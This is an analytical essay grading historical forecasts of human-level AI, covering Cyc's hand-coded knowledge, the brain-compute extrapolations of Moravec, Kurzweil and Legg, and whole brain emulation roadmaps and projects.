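In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners wanted machines that could reason from large stores of knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. They bet that many processors drawing logical inferences in parallel would supply the necessary power. A new institute, ICOT, began work in 1982.

By the early 1990s ICOT had built working parallel inference machines and the software to run them, and its leaders said this achieved their main technical aim. Outside observers tended to judge the project by its original promises. The machines did not converse or translate as people do, and Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling them, partly because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised ones lost their advantage. The project partly met its hardware goal, but the forecast of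 intelligent computers within ten years failed.

Lenat and Feigenbaum shared the Japanese planners' belief in the importance of knowledge but doubted that parallel hardware would help much. They pointed out that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. Both groups misjudged parallelism. Today's neural networks depend on enormous numbers of parallel operations, but these are arithmetic on learned numbers rather than logical inference.

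American companies responded to the Fifth Generation project by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984.

### Writing down common sense

Cyc was meant to fix the main weakness of expert systems, their *brittleness*. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People avoid such mistakes by using general knowledge or comparing the situation to a familiar one. Lenat wanted to give a computer the same abilities.

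In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, encoding each article's facts and what its writer assumed readers knew. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. To infer this, a computer needs the knowledge that people react only to events they are aware of, that a life is one continuous stretch of time, and that news of famous people spreads.

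At first the team stored this knowledge in *frames*, records that each describe one concept using labelled slots. The frame for irrigation had slots for what moves (water), where it goes (the ground) and what benefits from it (plants). The team put most of the remaining detail in a general frame for transporting things, so that other concepts could inherit it.

Even simple facts had to be encoded with care. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the wings are short in absolute terms, short beside those of other water birds, or small for the bird's body. The team listed six readings. In the encyclopedia, the sentence had the last and most complicated meaning, that grebes have a lower ratio of wing to body than typical water birds.

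Frames were awkward for representing sentences about beliefs, or sentences like "every married person married someone", so the team moved to formal logic. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the resulting system, which treats most statements as true by default within a stated context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. When two statements conflict, Cyc compares the arguments for and against. Lenat had abandoned certainty numbers like MYCIN's 0.6 because rule-writers ended up adjusting distant decimal places to make one rule override another.

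### Why reading was supposed to take over

Lenat's earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, started with little knowledge and eventually ran out of useful things to find. He concluded that a system can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has.

Language posed the same problem. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrations to tell which group is meant. A computer therefore needed some common sense before it could learn more by reading.

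Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed entering the first stock of knowledge by hand. They reasoned that people would add knowledge at a roughly constant rate, while the system would learn faster by reading the more it knew, so reading would eventually become faster than hand entry. Once the system had absorbed what humanity knew, it would have to make discoveries of its own.

How large a stock was enough? They cited three estimates of the number of concepts a person has:

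- 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
- Minsky's figure of four lasting memories an hour, over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, gives 800,000.

All three estimates come to about a million, but they count concepts and leave out most of the connections between them, which made up much of the work. The paper mentions that counting brain cells gave much larger numbers, but sets those aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

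### The forecasts and the results

The Cyc papers contain some of the most specific forecasts in the history of AI, with costs as well as dates.

| Published | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode the encyclopedia and most of the common sense beneath it in about ten years, with about 150 person-years of work | Lenat reported a million hand-written axioms in 1995, but the team had not encoded most encyclopedia knowledge | Failed |
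| 1987 | Enter under a million frames in about ten years, for about 200 person-years and $50 million | The project had used an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million by 2001, and entry continued | Failed |
| 1987 | Spend perhaps another decade on learning by reading, and reach human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | Cyc had not done so by 2026 | Failed |
| 1990 | The project might be complete within five years | It continued for decades | Failed |
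| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | People were still checking each new axiom by hand in 2023 | Failed |

The 1990 forecast comes from *CYC* (Lenat and Guha, 1990), a report on the project's first five years. Estimates of the remaining work rose as the project went on. In an interview before 1997 (*CYC-O*), WIRED asked Lenat why the number of rules needed had gone from one million to two million and then four million. He replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and that 20 to 40 million more items had to be added over the next decade.

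These forecasters were more careful than Simon or Minsky. The 1985 plan gave measures of progress and listed the failures that should make the team rethink the project. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum ranked their claims by confidence. They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle "overwhelming", but said there was only a "moderate basis" for the three-stage programme and "suggestive evidence" that anyone could carry it out before 2000. Their ranking was right, since the claims they trusted least did worst. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started out knowing there was little chance of success.

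In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the final totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour and four times the money forecast in 1987. The size of the knowledge base is harder to compare with the forecast because one frame can hold many facts.

Cyc's abilities are hard to judge because Lenat's company, Cycorp, published no systematic evaluation. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the few independent experts to question the system, tried it in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what was advertised. By 1995, prototypes found errors in databases, such as employees listed as hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical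 studies. A doctor could type a request in English and was supposed to get back a list of patients with the reasoning behind each choice. This was useful, but expert systems already did narrow jobs of this kind.

### Why the takeover never came

The simplest explanation for the failure is that coding knowledge by hand took too much labour. Each fact needed a trained person to settle questions like the one about grebes' wings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Cyc eventually received far more labour than its founders had asked for and still did not learn by itself.

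The totals allow a rough test of the theory. By 1995, a million axioms had taken about 100 person-years, or about 10,000 axioms per person-year. Liu's figures average 15,000 per person-year over the whole project. If learning had sped up as knowledge accumulated, output per person should have risen many times over, but it rose by about half. The comparison is crude because staff also built reasoning software and served customers, but it shows little sign of the predicted takeoff.

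Brittleness is harder to judge. The Cleveland Clinic project needed new medical knowledge and a new interface, so Cyc's breadth did not eliminate specialist work. But Lenat later said that the project took 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that most of what the system used was already there. If so, the general knowledge was reusable, although the figure comes from the company and does not show how the system handled unexpected cases.

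Another explanation is Dreyfus's, that people cannot turn much of what they know into rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that their principle might not fit some tasks, including perception and movement, but they did not concede this for language. In 1987 they listed the thought "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers looking for an easy way out. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle questions such as who "they" are in the sentence about the police. Large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, now routinely answer such questions without anyone having written the rules.

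The theory's claim that knowledge drives ability has partly held. Feigenbaum (2003) still argued that vision programs worked only in specific situations because they lacked breadth of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. Language models do hold a vast amount, but they absorb it from text. The claims that people had to write the first large stock by hand, and that this had to come before programs could learn by reading, both failed. Some of the predicted effects, including tutors available at any hour and programs that work with people as colleagues, have partly come true through programs that learn from text.

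### What the defenders say

Cyc still has admirers, including the economist Robin Hanson, but its defenders no longer argue for hand-coding alone. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrid systems, argue that language models produce plausible text that may be wrong. A system like Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from, so they expect any trustworthy general AI to combine the two approaches. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up their argument, but notes that Cyc is complex and proprietary, and suggests that its secrecy may be one reason few outside researchers adopted its approach.

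Hybrid systems have since done well in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to propose proofs and the proof checker Lean to test them. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The result supports the defenders' claim that formal checking makes a learned system more reliable, but it gives less support to Cyc's original theory, because Lean checks proofs and does not supply common sense.

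Hand-written knowledge still matters there. Volunteers wrote much of Lean's library of definitions and theorems, and AI systems build on it. But mathematicians had already agreed on exact definitions, so the volunteers did not face the ambiguity that Lenat blamed for Cyc's rising estimates.

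## Computers that match the brain's speed: Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

While Lenat's team wrote rules by hand, other forecasters argued that AI mainly lacked computing power. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in the price of computation to find the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. They expected human-level AI at roughly that time. "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power", the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

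In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec traces the idea to the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer judge distances from camera images. The computer was far too slow, even though this task was only a small part of what a nervous system does. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field was waiting for "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec estimated the amount of switching in a brain and concluded that matching it would take about a trillion operations per second, a million times more than his laboratory's computer could manage. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, but nobody started one.

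Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because laboratories bought cheaper machines as their budgets shrank. After 1990 the power available to AI researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess was the main exception. Chess programs improved throughout, because computer companies lent their fastest machines to run them.

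### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it does and robot vision programs already did something similar. The 1998 calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
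2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections per second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

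Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and arrived at 10 trillion calculations per second, which *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The newer figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons.

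The fourth step is the riskiest. It assumes that imitating tissue that plans or understands speech takes about as much computing power as imitating the same volume of tissue that detects edges. Moravec offered Deep Blue as a check. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each of the 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined every second, so matching it at chess would take about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible, so the check adds little.

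AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain by how fast it moves information. One TEPS, or traversed edge per second, means following one link in a large network each second. The estimate for the brain is 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS, slightly more than the supercomputers of the time could do. Matching that would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. This is much more expensive than estimates based on arithmetic suggest, because computers are better at calculating than at fetching data.

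### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil built a broader theory on the same foundation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress speeds up because each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next and because success attracts more resources. He thought that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. He counted five computing technologies since the 1890 US census, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

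The essay includes a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*:

*V* = *c*₁*W*, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is exponential growth. If spending on computation also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself grows, and Kurzweil called the result double exponential. The historical data seemed to fit, since computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The model has no term for chip design becoming harder as circuits approach the size of atoms, so growth in the model cannot slow down.

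For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. His fitted curve for the speed that $1,000 buys in a given year is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

and it reaches the brain's speed late in 2023. Elsewhere in the essay he gives "around 2020".

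Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need the right software as well as enough computing power, and he expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument in his 2005 book and explains how he arrived at 2029. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain measurements were also doubling, and that models soon followed the data. He concluded that a computer should pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that this argument shows only that software will improve quickly in some sense, and never compares its pace with that of hardware.

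Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045, is when he expected the *Singularity*, a change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. He put the combined speed of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and estimated that $1,000 would buy that much computing in the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, one year's production would then be a billion times more powerful than all of humanity. AI Impacts questioned why the threshold should be a billion, since on the same figures a year's production would equal all human brains in the early 2030s.

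Kurzweil has repeated both dates ever since. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do". This is a much harder standard than passing Turing's test, so he now has two different forecasts for 2029, both still unresolved.

### What $1,000 bought

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second, according to Nvidia. In 2025, about $1,950 had the buying power of $1,000 in 1998, so the card is a fair test of what that sum can buy, although its price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

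| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004 | Held |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | A PC with two high-end graphics cards reached it in 2009 | Held, many years early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | Home computers before 2030 | The RTX 5090 reached it in 2025 | Held |
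| Kurzweil, 2001 | 20,000 trillion | $1,000 around 2023 | The RTX 5090 was about 200 times too slow | Failed |

The card runs several times faster in the lower-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate, but it is still tens of times slower than Kurzweil's figure. His 1999 book predicted that a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would reach that speed in 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found that a desktop costing more than $10,000, which reached 11 trillion operations per second, was about 1,000 times too slow.

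Kurzweil argued that errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter, because even a very large error moves the date by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 200 moves the date by less than eight years. The actual pace was slower. Moravec noted in 1999 that a $1,600 laptop ran at just over 500 MIPS, and from then until 2025 computing power at roughly that price doubled about every 17 months. At that rate the same error moves the date by eleven years, and a computer matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain would cost $1,000 in the mid-2030s.

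A 2025 computer with the speed Moravec estimated for the brain could run neural networks that hold a conversation, write working code and describe a photograph, which no home computer could do ten years earlier. It could not run the strongest models, which need many linked chips in a data centre, or teach itself a person's range of skills.

Memory was one obstacle. Moravec estimated that a brain stores 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to keep about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they had for decades. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of the amount implied by either his brain estimate or that ratio.

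The other obstacle was training. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take the card about 95 years. Hardware that matches the brain's speed can run a trained network, but that speed is of little help in estimating how much computation the training takes. The researcher Ajeya Cotra later tried to fill this gap with a model that also used brain estimates.

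Moravec did foresee how training would work. He wrote in 1998 that learning could adjust a program's many settings better than overburdened programmers could, and that it would matter more as computers grew. Big machines "at the factory" would process large sets of examples, and the result would be copied into many smaller machines. This describes how AI companies work now well, and much better than anything in the Cyc papers of the same period.

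Moravec wrongly concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But a company that can copy a trained network millions of times has good reason to spend far more than that on the first copy. The most capable AI therefore appeared on very expensive computers, and the price of a home machine was a poor guide to when it would arrive.

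### The flood and the robots

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water, and theorem proving and chess were foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, because they had evolved over such a long time, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century. His ordering has partly held. Theorem proving was automated well before skilled manual work, but conversation, which he had placed among the highest peaks, was one of the earlier things large neural networks learned to do well.

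Moravec's robot forecasts did worse. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that by 2010 there would be robots "as big as people", with a lizard's abilities, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. No such robot was on sale that year. He was right that small robot vacuum cleaners would open the mass market. His date for a freely moving machine with human intellect, 2040, has not yet arrived.

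Moravec also wrote in the article that if the theory is wrong, researchers will someday find animal or human skills that robots lack even when their computers match the whole brain. He estimated that a lizard's brain is equivalent to 5,000 MIPS and a mouse's to 100,000. Home computers had passed 5,000 MIPS by 2010 without producing a robot with a lizard's abilities. But he set no deadline for the software, so a defender of the theory can always answer that programmers need more time.

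### Why audits of Kurzweil disagree

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Other graders have arrived at very different numbers.

| Grader | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% right |
| Nine volunteers, reported by Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong | 105 statements about 2019 | More than half strongly wrong |
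| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% right |

Kurzweil and Luu graded different lists of predictions, which explains part of the gap. Kurzweil's 86% includes 115 predictions he judged correct and 12 he judged essentially correct, meaning a year or two late. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure in an article and linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support. Luu graded the Wikipedia list as it stood when the article appeared.

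Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 also looked twice as far ahead as his forecasts for 2009, though both came from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong called the 2009 results pretty good for ten-year predictions and the 2019 results considerably worse. Luu read the 2019 data as showing that about 3% of the forecasts were true, close to the 7% Luu gave for the Wikipedia list.

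The result depends on how strictly the grades are counted, even when the list and the graders stay the same. In the 2009 audit, volunteers made 531 judgments. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. The share of correct forecasts is 27% if only "true" counts, 42% if "weakly true" counts as well, and 48% if the unclassifiable judgments are also dropped. The audit was lenient about dates, since a forecast for 2009 passed if it had come true by 2011. Some forecasts are hard to grade at all, such as one for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* that a growing part of most jobs would consist of the employee's own learning.

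Scores also depend on who does the grading. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* describes how Armstrong recruited volunteers from Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum. Eighteen signed up and nine did the work, each taking the statements in a random order. A second group, which judged without those precautions, was harsher and called 57% false or weakly false. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* suggested that even an honest forecaster could score himself much higher than strangers would, because he knows what he meant. A stranger who misreads an unclear sentence will usually mark it false, since most random statements about the future are false. But vague wording also lets a friendly grader mark almost anything true. Armstrong and colleagues found Kurzweil's self-scoring the most worrying part of the record, since it suggests he doesn't learn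 much from his mistakes.

For 2009, the volunteers' 42% is the most trustworthy figure because the graders were independent of Kurzweil and worked from a stated list, although each statement received only about three judgments on average. Even the more favourable audits support only part of the theory. Armstrong and colleagues tested the law of accelerating returns by imagining slightly different histories, in which a meteor delayed the evolution of life by millions of years or the ancient Greeks began an industrial revolution. Either event would have broken the law. The growth of computing power is much harder to disrupt, at least while industrial civilisation lasts. They concluded that the trend in computing was a good basis for forecasts, but that the universal law was almost certainly wrong.

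Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would add more than a year every year. Luu points out that American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and that its growth had been steady or slowing since 1950. By 2016, Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date for reaching that rate of more than a year every year.

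### Legg's forecast

In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AGI would arrive. He thought 2025 was the most likely year, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for ten years.

Legg began with hardware, expecting the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The first to do so on the standard test arrived in 2022. He concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". He thought more power would help with that search too, by making experiments faster and letting inefficient methods work.

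Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. Researchers already understood fairly well how the brain learns from reward, a process that resembles *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error. They understood the cortex, the brain's outer layer, much less. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce layered models that could predict sequences over time and fill the cortex's role. The methods he named did not achieve this. But today's language models are layered networks that predict sequences, and companies train them further with reinforcement learning, so his account of the algorithms has held up better than Kurzweil's expectation that the software would come from brain scans.

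In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to the 90% range. He argued that if people who knew as much as Legg disagreed with him, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He gave Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the mind, as an example of someone who disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that he had probably biased the sample by choosing whom to ask. In an interview from about 2011 he put the 90% point at 2050, so he may have accepted by then that the range was too narrow.

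At the end of 2011 Legg kept the same two dates, and the distribution he described has its midpoint at about the start of 2027. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. Separate programs had those skills by 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played games, described images and controlled a robot arm, came out in 2022.

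Legg has since defined AGI more precisely. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years after minimal AGI, also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot".

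### A hit, or one survivor among many?

Many people have used this method, so a few good dates were likely. In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the same calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and the three forecasts that Muehlhauser found from 1971 to 1992 also extrapolated computing power. Moravec alone gave several dates. In an early essay he compared technology with evolution and concluded that truly smart machines should exist by 2010. In *Mind Children* he put human equivalence at about 2028, though readers dispute whether he meant the intelligence or only the hardware. These forecasts also rely on the same trend line, so their agreement is weak evidence.

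The theory failed at least one clear test. Legg's post mentions that in 2009 a PC with two high-end graphics cards already reached about 10 trillion operations per second, which was Moravec's 1988 estimate for the whole brain. Nothing like human-level AI followed. Moravec had by then raised his estimate tenfold, for a sensible reason, and Kurzweil's figure was 2,000 times the 1988 one. A theory whose estimates vary this much cannot predict a date to within a few years.

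Computing power has done much to determine how fast AI advances, as Moravec thought, so a weaker version of the theory has done well. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics cards won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and progress since then has depended on ever larger amounts of computation. But the brain's speed has not marked any visible threshold, so the theory *partly held* as an account of what drives progress.

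Legg and Kurzweil also deserve some credit for not moving their dates. AGI researchers have tended to place AI 10 to 25 years ahead whenever they were writing, and anyone who does that for long enough will eventually be nearly right. Someone who always said "twenty years" would have predicted 2019 in 1999 and 2029 in 2009. Legg said 2025 both times, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. That makes luck a less complete explanation, although two people are a small sample and others who fixed earlier dates now get little attention.

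Whether the forecast dates were right depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Legg, who in 2009 expected sceptics to deny AGI when it came, was still giving odds on its arrival two months after those claims. His 65% forecast for minimal AGI before 2028 will get a Brier score of about 0.12 if it appears by then and about 0.42 if it does not, provided that people can agree on whether it did.

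## Copying a human brain: forecasts for whole brain emulation

Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain, learn its methods and write them into software. Under a more literal theory, *whole brain emulation*, researchers would scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run it. If the copy is accurate enough, it should think and behave as the original person would, so human-level AI could arrive without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

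Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop of specialists in Oxford, then set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) what copying a human brain would require. They distinguish a *simulation*, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style very well, but if a user brings up a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

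### The 2008 roadmap

The theory depends on an assumption called *scale separation*. A programmer can make a new computer behave like an old one by copying what happens to the bits, without simulating the electric currents in the old machine's circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain also has some level of detail below which the finer workings can be ignored. If it has no such level, they accept that emulation is infeasible. Their forecast therefore relies on a single theory, but they were unusually open in listing the assumptions that could invalidate it if false.

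They divide the work into three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Most workshop participants thought the images should resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).
2. **Translation.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its *synapses*, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It must then work out from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves.
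3. **Simulation.** A computer updates the model from moment to moment and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings.

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum physics. Finer models need far more computation, but they rely on better-understood physics and require less knowledge of what each part of the brain does. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The table gives the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at some of the levels, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it if past trends continued.

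| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Level 5, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
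| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments (small sections of neurons that each have their own electrical state), 1,000 operations per compartment and 10,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10²² operations a second. They concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. On the slower trend, human emulation before mid-century requires a huge budget. The forecast date is 2049 with $1 billion, compared with 2068 with $1 million.

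The dates in the roadmap's supercomputer column should all be about seven years later. The column is for a $1 million machine, but it starts from one that passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, which the roadmap's own appendix prices at about $100 million. At the assumed rate of progress, a hundredfold fall in price takes about seven years.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a much earlier date. He directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which had simulated parts of a rat's brain. He told the TEDGlobal conference that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Fildes's BBC report, *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*. On the roadmap's more optimistic trend, even $1 billion would not have bought the computing power for level 5 until 2022.

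*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) marked the tenth anniversary of Markram's forecast. No hologram had arrived by then, but Markram had persuaded the European Union to back a far larger effort, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. He said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

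Many neuroscientists thought the goal was unrealistic. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and later several hundred, signed a letter of protest asking the European Commission for an independent review of the project's science and management. Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, told the Guardian that the apparent aim of a larger simulation was "radically premature" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). A mediation committee recommended that the project set fewer, achievable goals and restore the research on cognition. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee.

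The project ended in 2023 after spending €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. It had not simulated a whole human brain, but it had produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and an online platform, EBRAINS, where researchers share data and models. It had also built personalised computer models of epileptic brains, which a French trial with 356 patients was testing as a guide for surgeons. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an expert review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praised these results and judged that the project had changed the field. Yves Frégnac, a project member, was less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American.

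Markram's forecast failed, but the project was a weak test of the roadmap's theory because it didn't scan and copy a single brain. It aimed to combine data from many experiments, beginning with mice, into a general model, and modellers had to estimate whatever data were missing. The roadmap's approach avoids many of those estimates by measuring an actual brain, which neuroscientists have been trying to do with much smaller animals.

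### Worms, flies and a grain of mouse brain

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons, was the obvious place to start. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, biologists published its *connectome*, a map of the connections between its neurons. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, though they noted that researchers still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons.

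Volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole worm, in 2011. Their simulated worm can crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals travel only from the simulated neurons to the body, not back. Measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical activity, so the modellers inferred the rest from other species. BAAIWorm, a more recent model, does respond to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Neither model has reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells associated with harm.

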